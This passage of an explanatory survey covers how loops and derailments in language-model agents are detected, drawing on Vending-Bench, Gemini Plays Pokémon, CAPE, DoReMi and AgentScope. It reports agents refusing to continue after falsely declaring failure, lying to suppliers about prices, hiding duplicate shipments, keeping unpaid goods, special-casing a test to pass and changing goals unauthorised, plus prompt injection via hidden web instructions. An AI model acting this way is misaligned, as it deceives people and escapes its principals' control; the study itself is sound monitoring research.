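A program could instead check whether any file has changed, since a test normally gives the same result on the same code. Shakey's world model changed after almost every attempt, which made comparison difficult. A coding agent's files are easier to compare, and OpenDev already saves snapshots of them so users can undo a step. A rule that allowed three test runs without a change to any file would fire at step 9, even if the agent varied the command. It would sometimes fire wrongly on a flaky test, which an agent may have good reason to run more often.

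OpenDev's own rule would raise no alarm in this run, because no call occurs three times. But it would misfire on ordinary debugging. Suppose an agent runs the tests, makes an edit, runs the tests again, makes another edit and runs the tests a third time. Read literally, the rule fires on the third test run, the fifth call overall, and the program skips that run even if each edit has fixed something.

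Saving space in the history can cause further false alarms. After the agent has read a file, OpenDev replaces the file's contents in the history with a one-line note of its length, so the agent may have to read the file again to recover them. In that case, a blocker that returned the earlier contents would help the agent more than one that only refused the call.

Some agents also succeed after a lot of repetition. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Jev repeated an action at least three times in 159 tasks across three tests and still completed 24 of them. Ending every run at the third attempt would have lost those successes. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a coding model that failed in 89 per cent of runs with ten similar actions in a row, so even stopping there would lose about one success for every eight failures it cut short. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on what else the program could do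 with the time, as with the robot and the glued cup.

Missed loops may be common. The same coding model's long repetitive sequences consisted mainly of calls that displayed one part of a file after another, when a search would have been quicker. The line numbers changed each time, so an exact fingerprint would not have matched. A similarity threshold could catch these calls, but it would also flag an agent that has good reason to read a long file from beginning to end. CANDID's second stage is meant to separate the two cases, but it relies on the same model that chose the actions. If that model was wrong about its progress, it may repeat the error and report progress where there is none.

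### Exit codes and tests as effect checks

Fikes and Wilkins needed people to write down the effects of every action. In a programming project, some of this work is already done, because the tests specify what the program should do and the exit code usually shows whether they passed. If a task includes a failing test that the agent must make pass, a monitor can check that test as a goal condition, like the last row of a triangle table.

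However, an exit code is only an observation, and an effect check also needs an expectation to compare it with. Coding agents often start by writing a test that should fail because of the bug, so if the test passes, the agent has not reproduced the bug. Similarly, the search command grep returns 1 when it finds nothing, which is the desired result when an agent is checking that it has removed every use of an old function.

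A failed command can also return zero. An agent may pass the output of a long test run to a second command that keeps only the last few lines. By default, most command-line shells then return the exit code of the second command, which succeeds even if every test has failed. To detect the failure, a monitor would have to read the test report or change the shell's settings.

A passing test also does not prove that the agent has reached the goal. In the debugging run, the user might want invoices to show the right date in every leap year, while the test covers only 2024. The agent could pass the test by adding a special case for 2024. The edit would succeed, the exit code would be zero and the goal condition would be true, but invoices in 2028 would still be wrong. This is the same error as accepting the soap in the wrong part of the bath, because in both cases the monitor checks a condition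 that is not quite what the user wanted.

The number of failing tests can serve as a progress measure, and in the debugging run it falls from two to one at step 4. But a large change often breaks many tests before the agent has finished it. A strict check on this number would interrupt that work, just as a distance check would have interrupted the robot's escape from the U-shaped obstacle.

Tests are also useless if the agent doesn't run them, which was part of the problem in the runs that o1 abandoned. OpenDev partly addresses this by checking the agent's to-do list before it accepts that the agent has finished. If any items are unfinished, it prompts the model to continue. This works only if the list includes the step the agent skipped.

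### Loops without a limit

A step limit will end any of these loops eventually, provided that it covers the part of the program that repeats. Hou and colleagues searched for agent programs in which no limit does. Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses Python code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common set of facts about which parts repeat, which parts call a model or a tool, which add to the stored history and which set limits. It can do this for eight frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. In a framework, a loop may exist only as a connection between components, with no visible loop in the code.
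2. It joins these facts into a graph that shows what can run after what.
3. It looks for cycles in the graph and keeps those that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the history.
4. It checks whether an effective limit covers each cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count. Neither does a limit on an inner loop if an outer loop can keep restarting it.

The tool found 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out cases that looked harmless, which left 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, a precision of 91.9 per cent. The other six cases had a limit that the tool did not detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

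IAL-Scan missed at least seven real faults. Hou and colleagues found these among the extra alerts from a coding agent and a plain language model that also searched the 264 projects. All three methods may have missed others, so the full number is harder to know. The filter was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults in three runs on the same candidates.

One confirmed fault is in a sample virtual assistant from Nvidia. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If the model kept returning nothing, the loop would continue with longer and longer requests. A detector that compares tool calls would miss this loop because it contains no tool calls.

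The confirmed faults affected 0.7 per cent of the projects in the study. This figure excludes projects that have a limit but set it far too high to be useful. Adding a limit to the Nvidia assistant would stop it from wasting money on endless requests, but the user would still have no answer. The program would also need a fallback, such as trying another model or reporting the failure.

### What happens after the alarm

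The detectors differ as much in their responses as in what they compare.

| Program | What sets it off | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The same call and result four times in a row | Classifies the agent as stuck |
| OpenDev | The same call three times in 20 | Skips the call and warns the model, then asks the user |
| *AgentLoop* | Similar successive calls or results | Continues, writes an answer from the evidence so far, or stops |
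| *CANDID* | A repeated pattern that the model confirms | Blocks similar actions and does not let the agent finish |
| *RADAgent* | A repeated call | Tells the model to summarise |

The last two responses are almost opposites. RADAgent's instruction suits a model that has already done the work. CANDID prevents the agent from declaring the task finished during recovery, which suits an agent that is stuck partway through. Either response would be harmful in the other situation, and the repeated calls can look the same in both. To choose between them, a program needs a test of whether the agent has reached its goal. RADAgent's fallback is such a test, a separate check of the files on disk that took over in the two cases where the model did not follow the instruction and reached the call limit.

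Stopping an agent from looping does not necessarily help it solve more tasks. *SWE-smith* reports that simple changes to the agent program reduced repetition but did not seem to increase the number of problems solved. Chen and colleagues found much the same when they tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B solved 25.3 per cent of tasks with the blocker and 25.1 per cent without it. It still proposed repeated calls in 71.3 per cent of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8 per cent without it. Having the model reflect when it got stuck, as in Reflexion, gave a success rate of 24.3 per cent.

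Their own remedy is to train the model on its loops. For each repeated call in a run, they find the first later call that is different and is not a repeat. They train the model to prefer that call in the situation where it had repeated itself. In the server task, this teaches the model to mark the server instead of searching again. The method needs no information about whether the run succeeded, but it can only use loops that the agent eventually left.

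After this training, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, and the average run took about five steps instead of 15. The success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. Before training, 85 per cent of runs with a loop had failed, compared with 68 per cent of other runs. If the loops had caused that whole difference, removing nearly all of them should have raised the success rate to around 30 per cent. Most of the looping runs would probably have failed anyway, because the tasks were too hard for the model.

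Larger models gained more. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 45.1 to 52.3 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. The share of Qwen3-32B's runs with a loop fell from 38.5 to 12.9 per cent. These models could apparently finish some of the tasks once they stopped using up their steps on repeated calls.

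## Simulated businesses and long games in which agents lose the task

An agent can avoid repeating itself and still lose its task. AutoGPT did this when it issued fifteen different commands, most of them for work nobody had asked for. Longer tasks give agents more chances to do this. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language-model agents on a task that lasts months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses.

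### Running a vending machine by email

The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email, and the goods reach its storage room a few days later. A sub-agent stands in for a person at the machine and can stock it, collect the cash and set prices. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using information about real companies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

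Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning. The prompt contains only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, but the agent can keep notes in three kinds of database. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens, unless the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes its cash and its unsold goods at their purchase price.

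One person who tried the task for five hours, without knowing it beforehand, finished with $844. Backlund and Petersson report these results for nine models, with five runs per model:

| Model | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean days until sales stopped | Mean days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
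| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Sonnet's net worth averaged more than twice the person's, but it grew in only three of the five runs, and in at least one run Sonnet sold nothing. In its best run, Sonnet kept track of stock and average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, so the model could do every part of the job, but not reliably.

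### From a late delivery to the FBI

The bad runs usually began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. A wholesaler would confirm the order and give an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent would tell the sub-agent to put the goods in the machine. The goods could still arrive later that day, but the sub-agent would find nothing in storage and report an error.

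Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days and 1,076 messages. After acting too early on a delivery, it went as follows:

1. The agent could not stock the machine, so it sold nothing. It also misread the rules and thought that ten days without sales would end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would.
2. At message 190 it searched for emergency contacts, and soon afterwards it wrote to an executive team about a "critical system failure". It was looking for a support team that did not exist.
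3. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business. The announcement had no effect on the simulation, which went on charging $2 a day.
4. The agent took the next charge for an unauthorised one. It complained to "all departments" at message 311, and at message 359 it addressed a report of financial cybercrime to the FBI.
5. When the agent program told it to continue, it refused at message 391 because the business was "dead" and the FBI had its assets. Later it declared the business physically impossible. Its last reply was empty.

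Most of these steps make sense if the previous one was right. Someone who really had closed a business would have reason to complain about a new charge. A check for identical repeated calls would have missed the emails, because each one was different. The end of the run resembles a stall, except that the agent had falsely reported failure.

Other agents made similar mistakes about the state of their businesses:

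| Model | What the agent assumed | What was true in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Its goods had arrived | They were still on the way |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | It was down to its last few dollars | It had about half its starting money |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The wholesaler had taken its money and sent nothing | The goods came after the agent's only look at its storage |

Haiku wrote to the wholesaler every day, shortening its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. The o3-mini agent first tried to find someone who could resolve the missing delivery. Later it began to describe tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them, and it did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. The agent program could easily have detected and diagnosed this part of the failure by counting replies without a tool call, and it could have reminded the model of the correct format. Instead, it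 answered each message with a general instruction to continue and use its tools.

An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245, wrote mostly useless replies for hundreds of messages, and then recovered by itself. Around message 1,081, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales.

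### Which checks would have fired?

In Sonnet's run, a precondition check could have prevented the first error. Stocking the machine requires goods in storage, and the agent had a tool that listed its storage. A program that called this tool before passing on the instruction would have found that the goods were missing.

An effect check on the delivery would also have fired that morning, as soon as the agent treated the order as complete, but only if it read the stock from the simulator. The agent's own account included the delivery, so a check that relied on it would have passed. Sonnet's long daily summaries of its stock and sales would not have helped the monitor either, because a summary based on a false belief only repeats that belief. SIPE had a similar weakness, since it assumed that nothing was wrong beyond what its user reported.

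The check could not have shown whether the goods were late, lost or never sent. That would not have mattered here, because the simplest response was to wait a few hours and look again. Backlund and Petersson make the same point about how a person could have recovered. The soccer robot with the blown fuse, by contrast, needed a diagnosis before trying again.

A kernel check could have saved the run even later. To stock the machine and sell from it, the agent needed goods in storage, a working machine and enough money for the fee. Once the delivery came, all three conditions would have been true in the simulator, regardless of what the agent had written to the FBI. An executive like PLANEX would then have stocked the machine.

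A progress check on net worth would have been slower. Buying stock leaves net worth unchanged, because the goods count at their purchase price, so a healthy new business also loses $2 a day until its first sale. The check would have to allow time for finding a supplier and waiting for delivery. If it triggered after ten days without an increase, it would detect a $20 fall in net worth, which could equally be due to high prices, a bad supplier or an empty machine. If the agent then made a new plan from the same false beliefs, it might write to the FBI sooner.

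A deadline in simulated days might never have passed, because simulated time moves when the agent uses a tool and apparently stopped when Sonnet stopped using tools. Sonnet still produced hundreds more messages, so the monitor would also have to count messages, much as a monitor for the Remote Agent needed a timer that did not depend on the stuck tasks.

Measured by net worth, an agent that gives up can also look better than one that keeps trading. The agent that gave up still had $476 by its own count, while GPT-4o finished with $335 on average, although it sold 258 items per run. Progress conditions for mobile robots used distance to a target, which a robot can't reduce by standing still, but a business with fixed costs and poor prices can lose more by trading than by closing.

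### Was a full memory to blame?

AutoGPT may have repeated failed commands because its history no longer fitted in the prompt. Backlund and Petersson considered whether a similar limit explained why the vending agents stopped making sales. They found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day each model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped, and concluded that growing input length could not be the whole explanation.

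That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models rises to 0.81. Even this would not prove that a full memory caused the failures, because an agent that uses few messages per simulated day will tend to fill its memory later and stop selling later, even if the two are unrelated. But seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory was full, five of them within about two weeks, so forgetting may have contributed to those failures.

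The individual runs are better evidence. An agent can mistake an expected delivery date for a completed delivery without forgetting anything. Haiku also stopped selling, on average, 24 days before its memory was full. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of memory, it did worse with more. Each setting had only five runs, but the result doesn't support the idea that a longer history would have solved the problem.

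### Gemini and Pokémon

A longer history also brought trouble in *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game that takes many hours to finish. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes an agent called Gemini Plays Pokémon. The agent program did a good deal of the work. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of what it supplied:

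- The model received a screenshot and selected data from the game's memory, along with a map of the places it had explored.
- Every 100 turns, the program replaced the recent history with a summary.
- Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out false claims.
- Two further instances of Gemini served as tools, one for finding routes and one for solving puzzles with boulders.

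In one part of the game, the developer removed the images and the agent played about as well. It evidently relied mainly on data from the game's memory, which is the kind of independent observation a monitor needs.

According to *Gemini 2.5*, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, although the model could accept more than a million. Google calls the observation anecdotal and gives no counts. The observation seems to conflict with the CodeGym experiments, where a model repeated itself more when its latest call was missing from the prompt. Both can be true, because an agent needs its latest results to avoid repeating the same calls, but may also copy old actions when its history contains thousands of them.

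Some of the agent's false beliefs about the game persisted. In *Pokémon Blue*, guards block the way into a city until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the player has to bring tea. The model confused the two versions and spent a long time looking for tea, which does not exist in *Blue*. Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information gets into the agent's goals and summaries. Shortening the history then doesn't remove the error, because the program carries the summary forward. The agent could also adopt odd strategies, such as deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint so that the game would move it to a healing centre.

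The search for tea would have been harder to detect than the missing delivery. The game's memory and the agent's own account both correctly showed that the agent had no tea, but the agent was wrong about what the guards would accept. An effect check on giving them tea would never have run, because the agent could not get any. A progress check on the number of new areas reached would eventually have fired but would not have identified the reason.

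The second instance of Gemini was in a poor position to help because it read the same goals and summaries and presumably had the same mixed-up knowledge of the two games. Such a critic can notice a contradiction within the context, but there is none to notice when the same false statement appears throughout. A useful check would have needed an outside source, such as a list of all the items in *Pokémon Blue*.

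### Results in 2026

Andon Labs has since replaced Vending-Bench with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end.

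In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the benchmark's rules and length have both changed. Epoch AI also publishes the scores in *Vending-Bench 2*, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not a second measurement.

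In the original test, all the models used tools less as time went on, with a marked drop after about 120 days. Andon Labs now reports that the best models keep up a steady rate for the whole year. Giving up partway through seems to have become rare among these models. But Andon Labs does not publish a count of derailed runs, and some recent models still do badly. Grok 4.3 started with $500 and finished with an average of $35.

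Andon Labs' newer accounts mostly describe a different kind of failure. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs by each model and four games in which they competed. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had actually paid by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These agents were still pursuing profit and had kept accurate enough records to know what they were misrepresenting. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the prompt or the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the figure.

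Agents also still make mistakes about the business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. A precondition check could have held back the payment until the supplier confirmed the order.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem. According to 新智元's account of a post by Andon Labs, the model recognised the test and recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods. It came twelfth with $9,628, which Andon Labs attributed only partly to its caution. An effect check would have found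 little wrong with the small orders, since they could arrive exactly as planned. The model was also right that it was being tested, so correcting its world model would not have made it order more.

A final balance shows none of this. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on vending operations at several sites, makes the same criticism of other business simulations. It lists tests in which agents run a supermarket, online shops or a cross-border business, and notes that some of them now measure progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

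Agents have done worse with real businesses. An earlier Claude agent that ran a kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, as Futurism reports. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes a larger trial by Andon Labs. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business, and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November. The tallies in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* come to these totals:

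| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Losses after three days are weak evidence of whether a business would have succeeded, because it has to pay for advertising before it can make sales. The ranking also favours the agent that spent least. A progress check based on profit would have the same fault, and would have raised more concern about Claude, which made eleven sales, than about Astra, which made none.

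### When the agent changes its goal

Every check described so far takes the goal as given. Sonnet's task was to make money from a vending machine, but after message 245 its aim was to wind up the business and stop the charges. Its emails were reasonable for that new aim, and a monitor that checked only whether they had been sent would have found no fault. A kernel check would also have missed the problem if it had taken its goal from the agent's latest plan, as in the example of the soap in the wrong part of the bath.

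The agent program can keep the original goal where the agent can't edit it and test the plan against that goal, if the goal has a condition that a program can check, such as "Have at least $1,000 on 31 December". "Make as much money as possible" has no such condition, so a monitor could not rule out that closing the business early was the most profitable choice.

To tell whether a change of goal was legitimate, a program would need to store not only the goal but also a record of who changed it and whether they had the right to. An agent should cancel a business's orders if the owner has decided to close it, but the same cancellations would be a derailment if the agent had made that decision alone. The observed state and the effects of each action could be identical in the two cases, so comparing a plan with its results cannot distinguish them.

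Execution monitoring also has no means of detecting an action that works exactly as intended but that nobody authorised.

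## Experiments that give language-model agents explicit monitors

The checks on the Kallie run and the vending agents were hypothetical. Several research groups have designed real ones, first for robots and simulated households and later for software agents. Their systems differ in who writes the conditions, what checks them, and what information the language model receives when a condition is false.

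### Telling the model what went wrong

Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, added a precondition check to a language model that plans household tasks. People wrote the preconditions for each type of action, for example that the agent must have a free hand before it grabs something. The check runs outside the model:

1. The language model describes the next step in ordinary words.
2. A second, smaller model finds the most similar action that the agent can perform.
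3. The program compares that action's preconditions with the state of the environment.
4. If they hold, the action joins the plan. If not, the program reports the failure to the first model, which suggests a corrective action.

The researchers tested this on 100 tasks in each of seven scenes in VirtualHome, a simulated household, with models from OpenAI's davinci-instruct line. They varied how much information the failure report included.

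| Response to a false precondition | Executable plans | Plans people judged correct | Errors resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 72.5% | 38.1% | – |
| Try the model's other suggestions | 76.4% | 38.9% | 4% |
| Report only that the task failed | 97.6% | 41.1% | 26% |
| Name the failed action and object | 97.9% | 42.2% | 33% |
| Name the false precondition | 98.3% | 42.6% | 42% |
| Name it and give three worked examples | 98.6% | 47.0% | 64% |

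An error counts as resolved if the plan gets past the failed step before the next error. Telling the model only that an action had failed was enough to make almost every plan executable. Telling it the reason as well made each correction more likely to work. Trying the model's other suggestions without telling it anything resolved only 202 of 5,370 errors.

Without the check, about half the errors were attempts to use an object the agent was not holding. Reflexion's agents often made the same mistake in ALFWorld.

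The gains in correctness are less certain. Five people judged each plan, and the percentages are all consistent with a total of 270 judgements, or 54 plans. If so, naming the false precondition instead of only reporting failure changed four judgements. The best version of CAPE reached 49.6 per cent, but it also used a new formula for matching the model's words to actions. In the runs without worked examples, that formula raised correctness from 42.6 to 48.5 per cent, more than the precondition check had added.

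Raman and colleagues also tested SayCan, an earlier robot planner that filters actions by their preconditions. It multiplies the language model's probability for each action by an estimate of whether the action is possible now, then chooses the action with the highest result. When SayCan was given perfect knowledge of the preconditions, every plan was executable, but people judged only 28.9 per cent correct. If the agent is sitting down, the filter removes walking from its options, but the model receives no feedback that the agent needs to stand up first. The comparison is a little unfair to SayCan, because VirtualHome has more than 50,000 combinations of actions and objects and the researchers let SayCan consider at most 1,500 at each step.

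Reporting the reason for a failure helped more on a real robot. The researchers used Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, for six tasks in each of two scenes. Nine of the 12 plans were executable when the program reported only that the task had failed, and all 12 were when it named the false precondition. The best version's plans scored 50 per cent for correctness, compared with 28 per cent for SayCan. These figures are rough because there were only 12 plans and little agreement among the judges.

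CAPE is built on the assumption that an action works whenever its preconditions hold, so it doesn't check the action's effects. It would allow every kick by the soccer robot with the blown fuse unless someone had listed a working fuse as a precondition.

### Conditions written by a language model

In *DoReMi*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) had the language model Vicuna-13B also write the constraints that a robot should satisfy during each step of its plan. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, checked the constraints every 0.2 seconds with a yes or no. After a "no", the robot stopped and Vicuna chose a new step, with the violated constraint in its prompt.

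In one DoReMi task, the robot builds a tower of brown, red and green blocks. One constraint while it picks up the green block is that the red block is still on the brown one. SIPE stored similar conditions as phantoms, but it relied on someone to supply the facts as ready-made predicates. DoReMi uses BLIP-2 to supply them.

The researchers compared DoReMi with four other arrangements. The table gives success rates for the strongest disturbances, such as dropped objects or inaccurate placement. A robot arm did the stacking tasks and a simulated humanoid robot did the others.

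| Task | No monitor | Repeat a failed step | Replan after each step | DoReMi | Replan after each step, with perfect observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks with placement errors | 31% | 74% | 75% | 86% | 91% |
| Stack blocks with placement errors and drops | 21% | 33% | 34% | 55% | 64% |
| Walk past obstacles | 40% | – | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Carry a box | 42% | – | 46% | 94% | 96% |
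| Collect food | 18% | – | 21% | 37% | 96% |

When a tower collapsed, the program that repeated failed steps detected the problem but kept trying to place the last block. Replanning had almost the same success rate because BLIP-2's general descriptions of the scene were too vague. With perfect observation, the success rate of replanning on the first stacking task rose from 75 to 91 per cent.

The obstacle task shows that timing matters. A perfect check at the end of each step was no better than no check, presumably because the robot had already hit the obstacle by then. Early detection also saved time when the robot dropped the box. At the highest drop rate, a version of DoReMi with a retrained BLIP-2 took 37 seconds on average, compared with 61 seconds for a perfect check at the end of each step.

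The weak result for collecting food came from the vision model, BLIP-2, which was right in 75 per cent of 138 test checks on that task. Training it on 128 more examples raised its accuracy to 95 per cent and the robot's success rate from 37 to 91 per cent. On a real humanoid robot, the same training raised success from 20 to 90 per cent for collecting food and from 20 to 80 per cent for stacking.

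Frequent checks need a very accurate detector. Before the extra training, BLIP-2 gave a false alarm in about a quarter of the checks where the constraint held. If its errors were independent, five checks a second would give about a 75 per cent chance of a false alarm in any second. Successive images are similar, so the errors probably cluster, which would make the real chance lower.

### How accurate were the conditions?

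Guo and colleagues did not score Vicuna's constraints separately. With the retrained vision model, the robot completed 96 per cent of the box-carrying runs at the highest drop rate. Faulty constraints therefore caused at most 4 per cent of those runs to fail, although unnecessary constraints may have slowed others down. The main constraint, that the robot was holding the box, is hard to get wrong.

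In their stacking example, Vicuna gave the step "pick the red block" the constraint that the robot is holding the red block. This is an effect of the action, so it can't be true when the action starts. The published algorithm checks every constraint until the action is finished, so taken literally it would stop the robot at once. The actual program must have handled this differently. In a triangle table, a statement's position shows when it has to be true, so an effect can't be confused with a precondition.

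Later in the example, the detector reports that the red block is no longer on the brown one. The next step, picking up the green block, requires the red block to be on the brown one. The step after that places the red block, which the robot has not picked up. This may be a misprint, but such an error would make a monitor reject a sensible action or approve a useless one.

Even small error rates add up over a long plan. If a model writes each condition correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, ten conditions are all correct only about 60 per cent of the time. ALFWorld would be a good place to measure the real error rate, because the game contains the correct preconditions and effects for its actions. A researcher could have a language model write its own versions of these, then count the missing conditions, which let failures go undetected, and the unnecessary ones, which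 cause false alarms.

### Plan-then-execute agents

For software agents, designs are easier to find than measurements. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a "plan-then-execute" design. A powerful model writes the whole plan, and an executor, which can be a cheaper model or ordinary code, carries it out step by step. A person or an automated verifier can inspect the plan before execution starts, and the agent can replan if a step fails.

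Del Rosario and colleagues argue that a ReAct agent can easily get stuck repeating a failed tool call, whereas an agent with a full plan can consider what the failure means for the rest of the task. For this claim they cite LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, rather than an experiment of their own.

One of their sample prompts asks the planner to describe each step and name the tool it requires. A program could use this to check that the agent calls the right tool, but not that the call has the right effect, because the plan doesn't include the expected effect.

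Fixing the plan in advance helps prevent unauthorised actions. If a web page contains hidden instructions to send someone the user's chat history, the executor won't add that step to a plan written before the agent read the page. The vending agent's plan would probably not have included writing to the FBI either. Replanning weakens this protection if the planner reads the text that caused the failure, because that text may contain the hidden instructions.

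*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) cites results for two systems that separate planning from execution. Routine reportedly raised the accuracy of multi-step tool calls from 41 to 96 per cent in business settings, and Task-Decoupled Planning cut token use by up to 82 per cent. Neither figure distinguishes the benefit of monitoring from that of a better plan.

### A scheduled graph with bounded recovery

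Wei's proposal, Graph Harness, replaces the free-running agent cycle with a graph of steps. An arrow from one step to another means the second depends on the first. Steps whose requirements are complete form the "ready set", which the scheduler can run in parallel. An ordinary agent has at most one step ready, because the model chooses each step only after the previous one returns a result.

In Wei's example, an agent has to fix a bug. It can search two parts of the code at once and read both files at once, but it must read both before starting its analysis. An ordinary agent would take 11 turns, while the graph would take six rounds.

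The graph cannot change during execution. If a step fails, a separate recovery component must first retry it, then try a local repair, and only then request a new version of the plan. Wei argues that this prevents endless retries and unnecessary replanning.

Wei's proposal has a formal specification and a plan for experiments, but no implementation or results. The specification includes a proof that execution ends under certain fairness assumptions, but a run can end without reaching its goal.

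Wei also surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and saw repeated failed recovery in three of four graph-based systems, but in none of seven that used a fixed set of states and transitions. Wei did not measure this formally and the groups are very small, but the pattern suggests that arranging steps in a graph doesn't prevent loops unless recovery is also limited.

Graph Harness keeps the failure history from the model that carries out the steps, unless the planner puts it into a new plan. The model therefore retries a step without a record of what failed. As with Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, the missing record could lead the model to repeat the failed call. The retry limit would end the repetition, but the attempts would be wasted.

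The other is the check on each step's output. Wei suggests checking that the output matches a required format. Like tool output schemas, this would not show whether the step had its intended effect, so the designer would have to write separate checks for that.

The planner also has to produce a correct graph. Wei cites a benchmark that found a 15 per cent gap between GPT-4's ability to plan a sequence and its ability to plan a graph. If the planner marks two alternative fixes as both necessary, the program may retry the one that failed, repair it and finally replan, even though the other has already worked.

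Recovery has become its own topic in this area. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) has separate sections on locating faults and recovering from failures.

### Failures as broken rules

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of check, a program called AgentScope. It converts the record of a run into a graph of reasoning and actions, then checks the graph against rules for ten types of failure. People wrote the rules, but a language model decides whether the agent has broken them.

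For a loop, the program compares two neighbouring groups of *k* steps:

*Aₜ* = (*nₜ₋ₖ*, …, *nₜ₋₁*)

*Bₜ* = (*nₜ*, …, *nₜ₊ₖ₋₁*)

The agent breaks the rule if, for some *t*, the second group repeats the first with no observable progress. When *k* is 2, the rule covers an agent that alternates between two actions. The language model compares purposes and results as well as commands, so it could also detect the debugging agent that kept rerunning the same failing test with different options.

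Another rule detects an "action mismatch", in which an action doesn't fit the purpose the agent has just stated. This would catch an agent that says it will save a file but then searches the web. It would miss most of Kallie's derailment, because Kallie's actions usually fit its stated purposes, which had little to do with the task.

The researchers tested AgentScope on two collections of failed runs. They made the first, AgentErrata, by inserting faults into 303 successful runs. The second, Who&When, contains 184 runs in which people had marked the mistake. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step with the mistake without having the solution to the agent's task.

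| Collection | Model | Judge the whole run at once | Judge step by step | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 8.9% | 30.0% |
| AgentErrata | GPT-5.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 31.4% |
| Who&When, automatically generated agents | GPT-4o | 16.7% | 15.1% | 28.6% |
| Who&When, automatically generated agents | GPT-5.1 | 21.4% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built agents | GPT-4o | 5.2% | 17.2% | 22.4% |
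| Who&When, hand-built agents | GPT-5.1 | 3.4% | 24.1% | 22.4% |

AgentScope's advantage was largest on AgentErrata, where the inserted faults follow the same ten categories as its rules. On Who&When, it had no advantage over step-by-step judging with GPT-5.1. Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope selects the one that best explains the final failure.

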